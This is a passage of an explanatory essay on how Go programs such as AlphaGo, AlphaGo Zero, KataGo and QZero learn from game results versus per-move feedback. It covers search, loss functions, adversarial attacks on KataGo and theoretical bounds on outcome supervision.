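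More data also reduces random error but not systematic error. With a hundred times as many games, the random error in an average result falls to a tenth. If an expert consistently undervalues some kind of move, marking a hundred times as many moves doesn't reduce that error. When games are easy to generate, a noisy label that is right on average can therefore be more useful than a precise one that is consistently slightly wrong.

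This argument depends on the result being what the designer wants, and in Go it almost always is. The margin of victory may be an exception. AlphaGo received the same reward for a win of any size, so it was not trained to seek larger wins. That works for a designer who only wants to win matches, but one who wants the program to win by as many points as possible needs a different reward.

### More information from the same final position

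A win or a loss is a single bit of information, but the board at the end of a game contains much more. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, uses this extra information. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random play, and its network learns to choose moves from its own search and to estimate winning chances from game results. Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that a game provides many positions from which to learn moves but "only one noisy binary result".

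To address this, Wu also trained the network to predict two details that determine the result, the final score and *ownership* (which player ends up with each of the 361 points on the board). Both come from the same mechanical count that decides the winner, so they still require no judge who understands Go.

For each point, the network gives a probability that Black will own it at the end. If it gives 90% and Black does own it, the penalty is −log 0.9, about 0.11. If White owns it, the penalty is −log 0.1, about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these penalties. Wu scaled the penalties so that the 361 points together count as much in training as the win or loss.

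Wu argues that this helps because it improves credit assignment. Suppose Black loses because a group in the lower left corner, which the network had predicted would survive, turned out to be dead. The result alone doesn't identify which part of the board the network evaluated wrongly. The ownership labels produce large errors in the lower left and small ones everywhere else, so training corrects the network's evaluation of that corner. The labels still don't show which move killed the group, because every position from the game gets the same final ownership map, just as every position gets the same result.

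Wu tested the techniques separately and found that the ownership and score targets "noticeably improve the efficiency of learning". The benefit lasted to the end of the test runs, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation (1.4 GPU-years against 74). Only part of that saving is due to the richer targets, because KataGo also included Wu's other improvements.

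Another of Wu's improvements produced more game results with the same amount of computation. AlphaZero searched equally hard on every move, although a game needs only decent play to yield a useful result. KataGo searched thoroughly on a random quarter of its moves, at first with 600 positions in the search tree, and stopped at 100 on the rest. This averages 225 positions per move, which allows more than twice as many games as searching 600 on every move. KataGo learned only from the positions it had searched thoroughly, but the quick moves brought each game to its result sooner. In Wu's tests, this mixture beat a variety of fixed search lengths.

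### Learning from results without human games or search

AlphaGo's self-play network began with human moves, and KataGo learned its moves from search, so neither shows how far a program can get by learning only from wins and losses. QZero, the program in Liu and Wang's *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), comes closer because it started from random play, used no human games, and never looked ahead in training or in play.

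QZero has a single network, which takes a position and outputs a number Q(s,a) for each of the 361 points and for passing. The number is the expected final reward after that move. A formula turns the numbers into a policy that gives higher probabilities to moves with higher Q. To train the network, QZero takes a recorded move from one of its own games and adjusts Q(s,a) towards

r − v(s′)

where r is the reward for the move, zero unless the game ends there, and v(s′) is what the opponent can expect from the next position. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who moved. QZero calculates v(s′) from its own Q numbers for the opponent's moves, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose them, with a small bonus for keeping the choice varied. This is a form of *Q-learning*. The results of games first correct the estimates for final moves, and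 those estimates then correct the ones for the moves before them, back towards the opening. In the terms used for labels, it is outcome-derived step feedback.

The method can reuse old games. AlphaGo's self-play rule can't easily do this, because its formula is only right on average for moves drawn from the current policy. QZero kept up to 300 million recorded moves and trained on random samples of them. But Q-learning can fail at the start, when the network's estimates are random and it is trained to match them. In three attempts to start this way, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an initial phase that used plain outcome labels, so the target for every move was the final result, +5 for a win and −5 for a loss. All three attempts with this phase succeeded.

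Its reward also depends on the winning margin. A win by m points earns 5 + 2·log₁₀(1 + m), and a loss by m points subtracts the same amount. Liu and Wang added the second term because earlier Go programs stopped competing for points once the result was hard to change. But it also changes which moves are best. Suppose White can take a certain win by half a point, which earns 5.35, or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning by 50.5 points and a 20% chance of losing by 1.5. The gamble earns 0.8 × 8.42 − 0.2 × 5.80 = 5.58 on average, so a program that maximises this reward should give up the certain win. KataGo's ownership targets don't have this effect, because KataGo uses its ownership predictions only to speed up training and not to choose moves, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

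QZero trained for five months on seven GPUs. It then played people on an online Go platform and settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur rank. Liu and Wang estimate that this rank corresponds to a rating of 2,000 to 2,100, compared with 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals. QZero was still improving steadily when they tested it.

Liu and Wang describe QZero's level as comparable to AlphaGo's, and give AlphaGo's rating without search as about 2,200. The AlphaGo paper doesn't support that number. It gives 1,517 for the network trained on human games, playing without search, and 2,177 for a version that searched but evaluated positions with the value network alone. The complete program was rated 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on many. If the scales are comparable, QZero is stronger than AlphaGo's human-trained network without search and much weaker than the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The scales may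 well differ, since one comes from an online platform and the other from a tournament between programs. Still, QZero shows that a program can learn to play Go well from results alone on modest hardware. Liu and Wang leave open whether the same method could reach professional level, and whether it would need more or less computation than training with search.

### Weak players that beat KataGo

A program can win nearly all of its games and still have a serious weakness, if its usual opponents never exploit it. Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, by then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained new programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

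An adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained much as KataGo had, using search to guide its moves and learning a value estimate from wins and losses, but it learned only from its own turns. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since a random player would never beat KataGo and would have no wins to learn from, the team began with weaker versions from earlier in KataGo's training and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

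The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo had surrounded most of the board, but a few of the adversary's stones remained inside that area. Human players would have agreed that those stones were dead. But the games used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which don't count an area as a player's territory while it still touches an opponent's stones, so KataGo lost.

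Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, which barely changed its strength, and trained a second adversary. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group because KataGo doesn't respond to the threat in time. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

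The adversaries are bad at Go, and human amateurs beat them. The ring attack also works on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary never trained against, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also describe separate work in which Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero without search, and 65% when the copy used search.

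KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training games. Tseng and colleagues report in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) that this helped but did not solve the problem. They trained an existing adversary further against a May 2024 version of KataGo, and it then won 56% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 search passes per move. The adversary still captures a ring of stones, though a larger and more oblong one. Wang and colleagues' original attack had won more often against a KataGo without this extra training, so the defence seems to have made attacks harder and perhaps less varied.

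These experiments don't show that training on results caused the weakness. KataGo learned its moves from search and only its winning chances from results, so it isn't a pure case of outcome supervision. Wang and colleagues mention that image classifiers have a similar weakness, even though people label every training image separately. A simpler explanation is that such rings rarely came up when KataGo played against itself. An expert who marked every move of those games would also have seen few rings, and a network trained on her marks might have had the same weakness. To find out, someone would have to train two programs on the same positions, one from results and one from an expert's marks, and then attack both.

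## How final results are turned into feedback on each move

AlphaGo's self-play training gave every move in a game the same label, so only averaging over many games could separate good moves from bad ones. DeepMind had two ways to judge each move separately using the same wins and losses. One was to score a move by how much it changed the value network's estimate. The other was to run a tree search from each position and use the moves the search visited most as a training target. AlphaGo used its value network and search mainly to choose moves during play, while AlphaGo Zero also used both in training.

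### Training the value network

To train AlphaGo's value network, the team gave it a position s from a finished self-play game, compared its output v(s) with the result z, and changed its weights, written θ, by

Δθ = α · (z − v(s)) · ∂v(s)/∂θ

Each update moves the value network's output, v, towards the game's final result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The change is bigger when the output is further from the result. Repeating these updates over many positions reduces the average squared error, (z − v)².

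Every label is +1 or −1, but the network learns to output values in between. Suppose the player to move wins 60% of the games that continue from some position. If the network outputs v, the average squared error there is 0.6(1 − v)² + 0.4(1 + v)². This is 1.6 when v is 1, 1 when v is 0, and 0.96 when v is 0.2, which is the expected result and gives the smallest error. The remaining 0.96 is due to chance, so no network can remove it. In practice, almost no position beyond the opening comes up twice, so the network averages across similar positions, which it evaluates with the same weights.

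The team first trained the network on complete human games, and it memorised them. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, and the human games supplied about 184 positions for every result. A network with millions of weights can do well on such data by learning to recognise each game and output its result. Silver and colleagues report an average squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on held-out games.

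The AlphaGo team then trained the network on the self-play set, in which each of the 30 million positions came from a different game. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The set had about as many positions as the human one but nearly 190 times as many game results, so memorising games no longer helped. The training error was higher than on the human set because the network had stopped fitting the chance element in each game's result.

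### Scoring a move by the change in value

Go has no dice or hidden cards, so a position and a move together determine the next position, s′. It is then the opponent's turn, and v(s′) is the opponent's expected result. The estimated advantage of the move is therefore

−v(s′) − v(s)

For move 43 in the earlier example, v(s) was 0.04 (a 52% chance for Black) and White's v(s′) was 0.26, which gives −0.26 − 0.04 = −0.30, as before.

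This subtraction is sensitive to errors. If each estimate is typically off by 0.1 and the two errors are unrelated, the difference is typically off by about 0.14. Move 43 would still stand out despite an error of that size, but move 41's advantage of only +0.04 would be hidden. Errors that affect both positions equally cancel out. For example, if the network evaluates a dead group in the corner as alive, and a move on the other side of the board doesn't change that evaluation, the mistake doesn't affect the move's score.

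Playing positions out to the end instead of using a network would take a lot of computation. In an even position, the average of 100 random playouts has a standard error of 0.1. To measure an advantage of 0.04 to within 0.02, a program would need about 5,000 playouts from each of the two positions. A value network shifts that computation to training.

The value network's estimates also depend on which player produced its training games. AlphaGo's value network learned from games that its policy played against itself without search, so it estimated how such games would end. For the version that beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind instead trained the value network on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself with search, and repeated this several times as the program improved. AlphaGo Zero also used self-play games with search to train its policy.

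### How AlphaGo Zero searches

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), replaced AlphaGo's separate networks with a single one that has two outputs, (p, v). The first output, p, gives a probability for each move, and the second, v, is the expected result. The search builds a tree of positions and stores four numbers for every move a from every position s in it:

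- N(s,a), the number of times the search has tried the move
- W(s,a), the sum of the values it got by doing so
- Q(s,a) = W/N, the average of those values
- P(s,a), the probability that the network gave the move

Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, begins with *selection*. From the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

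and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. U is the bonus for probable but little-tried moves that AlphaGo's search also used. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so over a long search the choice depends more and more on Q.

Selection continues until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. *Expansion* adds that position, and *evaluation* runs the network on it once. The network's move probabilities become the P values for the moves from that position, and its v becomes the value of the whole simulation. AlphaGo Zero uses v alone, without crude playouts, unless the game has ended in that position. In that case, the rules determine the result.

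In the last step, *backup*, the program returns along the path it took. For every move on the path it adds 1 to N, adds the new value to W and recalculates Q. The value changes sign from one move to the next because the players alternate.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 simulations with c = 1, the numbers might be:

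| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.286 | 0.386 |
| B | 0.3 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.042 | 0.392 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.091 | 0.391 |

The network gave A the highest prior probability, but the positions that followed A were worse than those after B, so the search shifted its visits to B. If the search ran one more simulation, it would choose B again. Suppose the new position had a value of only 0.05 for the player. B's W would rise from 24.50 to 24.55, but its Q would fall to 0.346 and its total score to 0.388, so the next simulation would try C.

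At the end of the search, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities π, with π(a) proportional to N(a)^(1/τ). Lowering τ, called the temperature, gives the most visited move a larger share of the probability. At τ = 1 the probabilities are the shares of the visits, here 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It played the first 30 moves of each game at τ = 1 to get varied games, and after that always chose the most visited move. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it would occasionally try moves the network had rated as unlikely.

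The visit shares reflect both the values found by the search and the probabilities the network assigned beforehand. In the table, C has a much higher average value than A but only half as many visits, because the network initially gave it a low probability. The network's influence on the shares fades only as the search gets longer.

### The loss function

For every position in its self-play games, AlphaGo Zero stored the search probabilities π and the final result z. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

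l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted value, as in AlphaGo's value network, and it is the only term that contains the game's result.

The second term, the cross-entropy, compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. It is −Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over the moves. It is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often. In the three-move example, it is −(0.2 log 0.6 + 0.7 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.18. Its minimum is 0.80, when the network's probabilities equal the search's.

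In the third term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of all the squared weights, and c is 0.0001 (a different constant from the c in the selection rule). This regularisation discourages large weights, which a network tends to need to fit the peculiarities of individual games. The first two terms count equally.

AlphaGo Zero trained on many positions from each game, which had led to memorising when the team used human games. But it drew only on the latest 500,000 self-play games, so new games kept replacing old ones. Silver and colleagues also credit the shared network with limiting memorisation, since it had to use one representation to predict both moves and results. Compared with separate networks, the shared network was slightly less accurate at predicting moves, but it predicted results better and raised the program's rating by about 600 points.

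### One update after a lost game

Suppose the program plays B in the example position and later loses the game. As in the earlier example of a win-loss update, training adjusts the raw scores behind the probabilities directly, with a step size of 0.1. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a move's raw score is p(a) − π(a), which is 0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0 for C. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers A's score by 0.04 and raises B's by the same amount. The last column shows the changes AlphaGo's self-play rule would have made after the same loss.

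| Move | Network before | Search target | After AlphaGo Zero's update | After AlphaGo's win-loss update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.2 | 0.583 | 0.626 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.7 | 0.316 | 0.275 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.099 |

The two rules have opposite effects on the probabilities of A and B. The win-loss rule makes B less likely because the game ended in a loss. AlphaGo Zero's rule makes B more likely because the search preferred it, and the policy columns would be the same if the game had ended in a win.

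Losing the game does change the value. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2, the first term of the loss function is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and a gradient step with a step size of 0.1 lowers v from 0.2 to −0.04. A win would have raised it to 0.36. In the real program, both outputs depend on the same weights, so correcting the value can also shift the move probabilities slightly, but the loss function doesn't reward making B less likely.

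A probability of 0.316 is still far from the target of 0.7, but the network gets a target like this for every position. As the network improves, the search that uses it improves too and produces better targets. Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of *policy iteration*, a method that alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and using that estimate to improve it.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days on 4.9 million games of self-play, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone, which simply played its most probable move, reached 3,055. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. The search therefore still played far better than the network alone after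 40 days, so the network could still learn from it.

### Process supervision in timing only

AlphaGo Zero's policy gets more detailed feedback than it would from an expert labeling each move "good" or "bad". Each position has its own target, which covers all the legal moves, including those the program didn't play. This counts as process supervision if the term means feedback on each step.

The judgements nevertheless come from wins and losses. The search ranks B higher because the positions after B have higher values, and the network learned those values from the results of earlier games. Results also determined which network produced the games. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. It had to win more than 55% of them to start generating new games.

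A bug that favoured Black in the final count would therefore distort the targets too, and the search would favour desperate moves for White in positions that are actually even. So AlphaGo Zero's targets give feedback on each move that is derived from outcomes, although they don't depend on the result of the game being played, because each search finished before that game did.

The search adds computation to what the final results provide. It uses the rules to work out the positions that each move can lead to, and finds consequences that the network missed in a single pass. Training the policy then resembles imitation, except that the policy learns to match the output of a search guided by the same network. Unlike a human player, the search improves as the network does, and it can provide a target for any position the network reaches.

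### When the value estimates are wrong

Silver and colleagues claim that AlphaGo's search usually selects much stronger moves than the network does. Dwarkesh Patel overstates this in the introduction to his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Eric Jang, where he writes that the search "suggests a strictly better action every single move". Jang says that the values further down the tree give a very good estimate of a position's value, "assuming they're all correct and you've searched deep enough".

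In the three-move example, suppose move B leaves a group of stones open to capture, but the network evaluates the group as safe. Nearly every simulation that passes through B then returns a value that is too high. The search keeps visiting B, so the target for B is 0.7 and the network learns to play a losing move. Running more simulations doesn't help if they all end at positions the network misjudges in the same way, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share.

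A deeper search may overcome the error by reaching the capture, but only if it tries the reply that starts it. Suppose the opponent has two replies, and the network gives the ordinary one a probability of 99% and the one that starts the capture 1%. The ordinary reply has an average value of 0.2 for the opponent, and AlphaGo Zero gives untried moves a Q of 0. With c = 1, the search has to visit the position about 580 times before the bonus for the untried reply is large enough for the search to select it. With 1,600 simulations in total, many positions a few moves ahead never get that many visits.

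Ladders may be an example of this. A ladder is a capturing sequence of forced moves that can run diagonally across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. This may be because a long ladder ends further ahead than the search looks, so the search can't correct the network's wrong evaluation of it.

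Self-play can correct such errors over time. If the program keeps playing B and the opponent keeps capturing the group, the losses lower the value of the positions after B, and the search chooses B less often. But the opponent is the same program and may also fail to find the capture. This may be why self-play didn't fix KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups.

Wrong value estimates can also make the recorded results wrong. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned self-play games that it judged hopeless, and recorded them as losses based on its own estimates. As a check, the team had it play 10% of games without resigning, and set the resignation threshold so that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned.

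### How much outcome data can teach in theory

Final results were enough to teach AlphaGo Zero excellent moves in one game, Go. Jia and colleagues ask more generally how many more episodes a program needs if it sees only each episode's total reward R instead of the reward for each step. Their program learns from n recorded episodes and can't generate new ones.

They propose to fill in the missing rewards. From a set of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the function r̂ that minimises

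Σ (r̂(s₁,a₁) + … + r̂(s_T,a_T) − R)²

where the outer sum runs over the recorded episodes. It then trains on the rewards that r̂ assigns to each step as if they were real. The danger is that r̂ could be too high on some steps and too low on others. These errors might cancel in the recorded episodes and then add up under a new policy that chooses different combinations of steps.

How bad this can get depends on how well the recorded episodes cover what the new policy would do. To measure coverage, Jia and colleagues divide how often the new policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there by how often the recorded policy does. The largest ratio over all situations and actions is the coverage coefficient C. Earlier analyses often compared the probabilities of entire episodes instead, which can give enormous numbers. For example, a program might press a left or a right button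 at each of 100 steps, where the situation is just the number of the step. If the recorded policy pressed buttons at random and the new one always presses left, C is 1 divided by ½, or 2, while the ratio for the whole episode is 2^100, about 10^30.

Their main theorem uses the smaller number. If the true reward function is among K candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated total reward of the new policy is at most a constant times

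T^(3/2) · √(C · log(K/δ) / n)

A number of episodes proportional to T³ · C · log(K/δ) / e² is therefore enough to keep the error below e. Even a learner that sees every step reward needs a number proportional to C/e² in the worst case, so step rewards can reduce the number needed by a factor that grows polynomially with T, but not exponentially.

The proof relies on many episodes passing through the same situations. Suppose r̂ overestimates the rewards before some situation s by an amount that varies between episodes. What happens after s doesn't depend on how the episode got there, so any path to s can be followed by any of the continuations from it. The errors after s therefore can't always cancel the errors before it, and the estimated totals would differ noticeably from the recorded ones. If the totals fit well, the error before any frequently visited situation must be nearly constant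 across episodes, and so must the error after it.

A polynomial amount of data can still be large. For an episode of 200 steps, T³ is 8 million, and doubling the length multiplies the bound by eight. The bound may be loose, and Jia and colleagues leave reducing these factors to later work.

### Advantages as step rewards

This theorem is of little use in Go, because the step rewards are already known to be zero until the end. Jia and colleagues also prove a more useful result for Go, that the advantage function of any policy μ can serve as the step reward. The policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest expected result, because the advantages along an episode add up, on average, to the difference between the new policy's expected result and μ's, which is fixed.

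The same doesn't hold for Q, the expected result after an action. Jia and colleagues prove that in some tasks, the policy that maximises the sum of Q values falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

A two-move example shows how this can happen. A player can make a safe move, which leads to a 60% chance of winning whatever the player does next. A sharp move wins for certain with the right follow-up and loses with the wrong one. The policy μ makes the safe move, and after the sharp move it would always choose the wrong follow-up. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the possible lines of play score as follows:

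| Line of play | Chance of winning | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move, any follow-up | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Sharp move, right follow-up | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |
| Sharp move, wrong follow-up | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.6 + 0 = −0.6 |

A program that maximises the sum of Q values chooses the safe move, because it counts the same 60% chance twice. The advantages rank the three lines correctly, and their sum along each line is that line's chance of winning minus 0.6, which is μ's chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero's search also uses Q, but it avoids this problem because it only compares moves from the same position and never adds up Q values over a game.

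The theorem assumes that the program can compute how actions lead to new situations, as it can in Go, and that its estimates of the advantages are accurate across all situations any policy might reach. Estimates that are accurate only for ordinary play, like KataGo's, don't meet the second condition.

### The case for exponential difficulty

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Emadi, who studies operations management, treats a reasoning chain like a production line in which only the finished product gets tested, and asks how many test results it takes to tell whether a particular step was done properly.

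The argument depends on how much of a step's effect remains after the later steps. Suppose Black is always either ahead or behind, and at each move there is a 5% chance that the players' mistakes reverse the lead. A player who leads with 50 moves left then wins only 50.3% of the time, because the lead will probably change hands several times before the end. A blunder at that point therefore has almost no effect on the result.

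Emadi measures the difference between two probability distributions with a standard quantity called the χ²-divergence. Let Δ² be the divergence between the situations that follow a good step and those that follow a faulty one, and let η be the largest fraction of it that can survive each later step. In the example with the lead, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. If k steps remain until the result, at most η^k · Δ² is left at the end. As long as that is no more than 1, distinguishing the good step from the faulty one with a total error rate of at most ε takes at least

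n = (1 − ε)² / (η^k · Δ²)

results, a number that grows exponentially with k. Turned around, the formula gives the "critical horizon", the furthest distance from the end at which n results can be enough. With a million results, η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps. At η = 0.7 it is only 32. Doubling the number of results at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

Nobody has measured η for Go, but if η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 59 million games to judge a move made 150 moves before the end. An independent judge who examined the position halfway through would reduce the minimum to about 22,000, because the move's effect would have to last only 75 moves. Emadi proves that it is best to space such checkpoints evenly if every step loses information at the same rate. A value network can't serve as the independent judge, because its estimates come from the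 same final results.

Emadi also warns against adding up the scores that such judges give. If one wrong step makes a whole task fail, a program that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time has an expected score of 99 out of 100, but only a 37% chance of completing the task. A single mistake matters less in Go, because the player can recover from it.

### Why the two results don't contradict each other

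Jia and colleagues' theorem gives a polynomial bound only while the coverage coefficient C stays moderate. Emadi notes that C grows exponentially with the number of steps in a long process where every step can fail, so the theorem gives no polynomial bound in his setting. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model writes one token after another, the situation is the entire text so far, so covering situations is about as hard as covering whole episodes.

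The exponential bound requires η to be below 1. If every situation leads to its own distinct successor, no information is lost, η equals 1 and the difficulty doesn't grow with distance. In the example with the lead, this would be a game between perfect players, where whoever gets ahead stays ahead. Emadi confirmed the predicted decay in simulated chains of ten states, but he had built them with η below 1. The simulations therefore test the formula, not how often η is below 1 in real tasks.

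The two learners also use different information. Emadi's bound applies to tests that use only final results, whereas Jia and colleagues' learner fits a reward function to everything that happened in each episode. The extra information can greatly reduce the number of games needed. Someone who records who is ahead after every move can estimate the 5% reversal rate from a few thousand moves and calculate that a lead 50 moves before the end gives a 50.3% chance of winning. Detecting such a small effect from wins and losses alone would take tens of thousands of games.

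Judging every step is harder than finding a good policy. If a blunder changes the chance of winning by a fraction of a percent, a program that can't detect it loses very little by repeating it. As the players improve and make fewer mistakes afterwards, the same blunder lowers the chance of winning by more, which also makes it easier to detect. Self-play may benefit from this, because results carry more information about early moves as the program gets stronger.

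Neither theorem describes Go well. Positions rarely recur after the opening, so the coverage coefficient is enormous, and AlphaGo Zero had to rely on its network to generalize from one position to similar ones. Neither analysis guarantees that this will work, but it evidently did. During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered the corner sequences that professionals play in the opening, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. The program learned these moves, which come long before the end of the game, even though all its feedback on moves derived from final results.

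## Feedback on moves from human players, and Move 37

AlphaGo Zero learned without human help, but the original AlphaGo started by imitating human players. In the training that Silver and colleagues describe, no expert graded AlphaGo's own moves, so AlphaGo is not a direct test of independent feedback on individual steps. Its imitation of human players and the dispute over Move 37, its most famous move, still give some idea of what an expert's grades could have taught it.

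### The network that copied human players

The 160,000 human games came from KGS, an internet server, and were played by strong amateurs ranked 6 to 9 dan there. In 35.4% of the games, the weaker player started with a handicap. The team set aside a million positions for testing and trained on the other 28.4 million, using all eight rotations and reflections of each board.

For each batch of m = 16 positions, training changed the network's weights, written σ, by

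Δσ = (α/m) · Σ ∂ log p(a|s)/∂σ

where a is the move a person played in position s, and the sum runs over the batch. This is the rule from the self-play stage with the result z fixed at +1 and people choosing the moves.

The network that predicted 57% of human moves was too slow to be useful in a match, because it averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board. The match version predicted 55.4%. Silver and colleagues played other networks against it, first without search and then as parts of the full program:

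| Network | Human moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins with AlphaGo's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 54.6% | 36% | 53% |
| Match version | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |
| Larger | 55.9% | 67% | 55% |
| Larger, averaged over eight orientations | 57.0% | 69% | 5% |

The larger network's accuracy is 1.3 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, or one or two more correct predictions per game for a player who makes 100 moves. Without search, the larger network wins 67% of its games, compared with 36% for the smaller one. A network can predict nearly all the routine moves and still lose by missing the one or two that decide the game, so networks with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in strength. Speed also matters during search. The averaging took 55 milliseconds per position, compared with 5 for the match version, so the search had time for far fewer positions.

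No network could predict every move, because strong players often disagree about the best one. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), some of whom later worked on AlphaGo, trained a network that predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions. They report that a 6-dan human does about as well.

Without search, AlphaGo's human-trained network won 99% of its games against GnuGo, an older program, but only 8% against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs. The network was much more useful for guiding the search. When the team replaced it with a cruder policy based on small patterns of stones, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,077.

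### Better at predicting people, worse at winning

For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design for three days each, one on the KGS games and the other through self-play. They then tested both on professional games from a separate collection. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves, and the self-play network predicted 49.0%. But within its first 24 hours of training, the self-play program had become a stronger player than the program built on the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that the self-play program may have learned a qualitatively different way of playing.

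"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" states that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won the professional games, but the paper's figures show the opposite. The human-trained network's average squared error was 0.207, compared with 0.177 for the self-play network. The self-play network was therefore better at judging who was ahead, although it was worse at predicting a professional's next move.

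The comparison doesn't show that human feedback in general is worse than feedback from results, because copying people's moves is only one way to learn from them. Amateurs played the human games, and a network trained on professional games might have done better. The self-play network was also trained on targets from a search, which took far more computation than reading moves from a file.

Starting with human games doesn't limit a program to human strength either. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master learned from human games first, then trained by the same method as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. The larger AlphaGo Zero later beat it 89–11, so the human games gave Master no lasting advantage. They may not have weakened it, though, because Master also differed from Zero in using hand-designed inputs and crude playouts.

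### An AlphaGo trained on experts' grades

Suppose DeepMind had replaced the self-play stage with independent step feedback. The network would propose a move, and an expert would look at the position and the move without seeing how the game went on. She would grade the move from 0 to 1, as her estimate of the chance that a strong player would win after it. Training would then change the weights by

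Δρ = α · (g − b(s)) · ∂ log p(a|s)/∂ρ

where g is her grade and b(s) is the average grade of the moves the network would play in that position. A blunder later in the game couldn't spoil the label of a good move. The network would learn to raise each grade separately, because a total over the game would reward it for playing longer games.

She wouldn't have to grade all of the roughly 128 million moves the network made in the self-play stage, since her grades would be less noisy than wins and losses. She could also grade a sample and train a reward model to predict the rest. At ten seconds a move, grading 100,000 moves would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks.

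Unlike a network that copies her games, this one could learn good moves that the expert recognises but wouldn't have played herself. Suppose people in some position nearly always play A or B, and an expert who sees C realises that it is better:

| Move | How often people play it | Expert's grade | Probability after imitation | Probability after long training on grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.50 | 60% | near 0 |
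| B | 39% | 0.50 | 39% | near 0 |
| C | 1% | 0.70 | 1% | near 100% |

One of Fan Hui's informal games against AlphaGo gives a small example of this. AlphaGo's search had predicted a reply to its own move, but Fan Hui played a different one. Silver and colleagues report that Fan Hui preferred the predicted reply in his commentary after the game.

A program trained on grades could therefore become stronger than its judge. Suppose the judge's grades accurately estimate her own chance of winning against an equal opponent. By the earlier theorem about advantages, the gains from each move in a game add up, on average, to the difference in results. If the program finds four moves per game that she would grade 0.05 above her own choice, and otherwise plays as she does, it wins 0.50 + 4 × 0.05 = 70% of games against that opponent. The program stops improving once it always plays the move she would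 grade highest.

Errors in her grades would lower the gain. Suppose 20 moves in a position are equally good, and her grades are typically off by 0.05 in either direction. The highest of the 20 grades will be about 0.09 too high on average, and training pushes the network towards the move that received it.

### Move 37

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, playing Black, put its nineteenth stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. People usually play on the third and fourth lines at that stage. A Google Arts & Culture exhibition page quotes the view that the move "goes against all conventional teaching", and reports that AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

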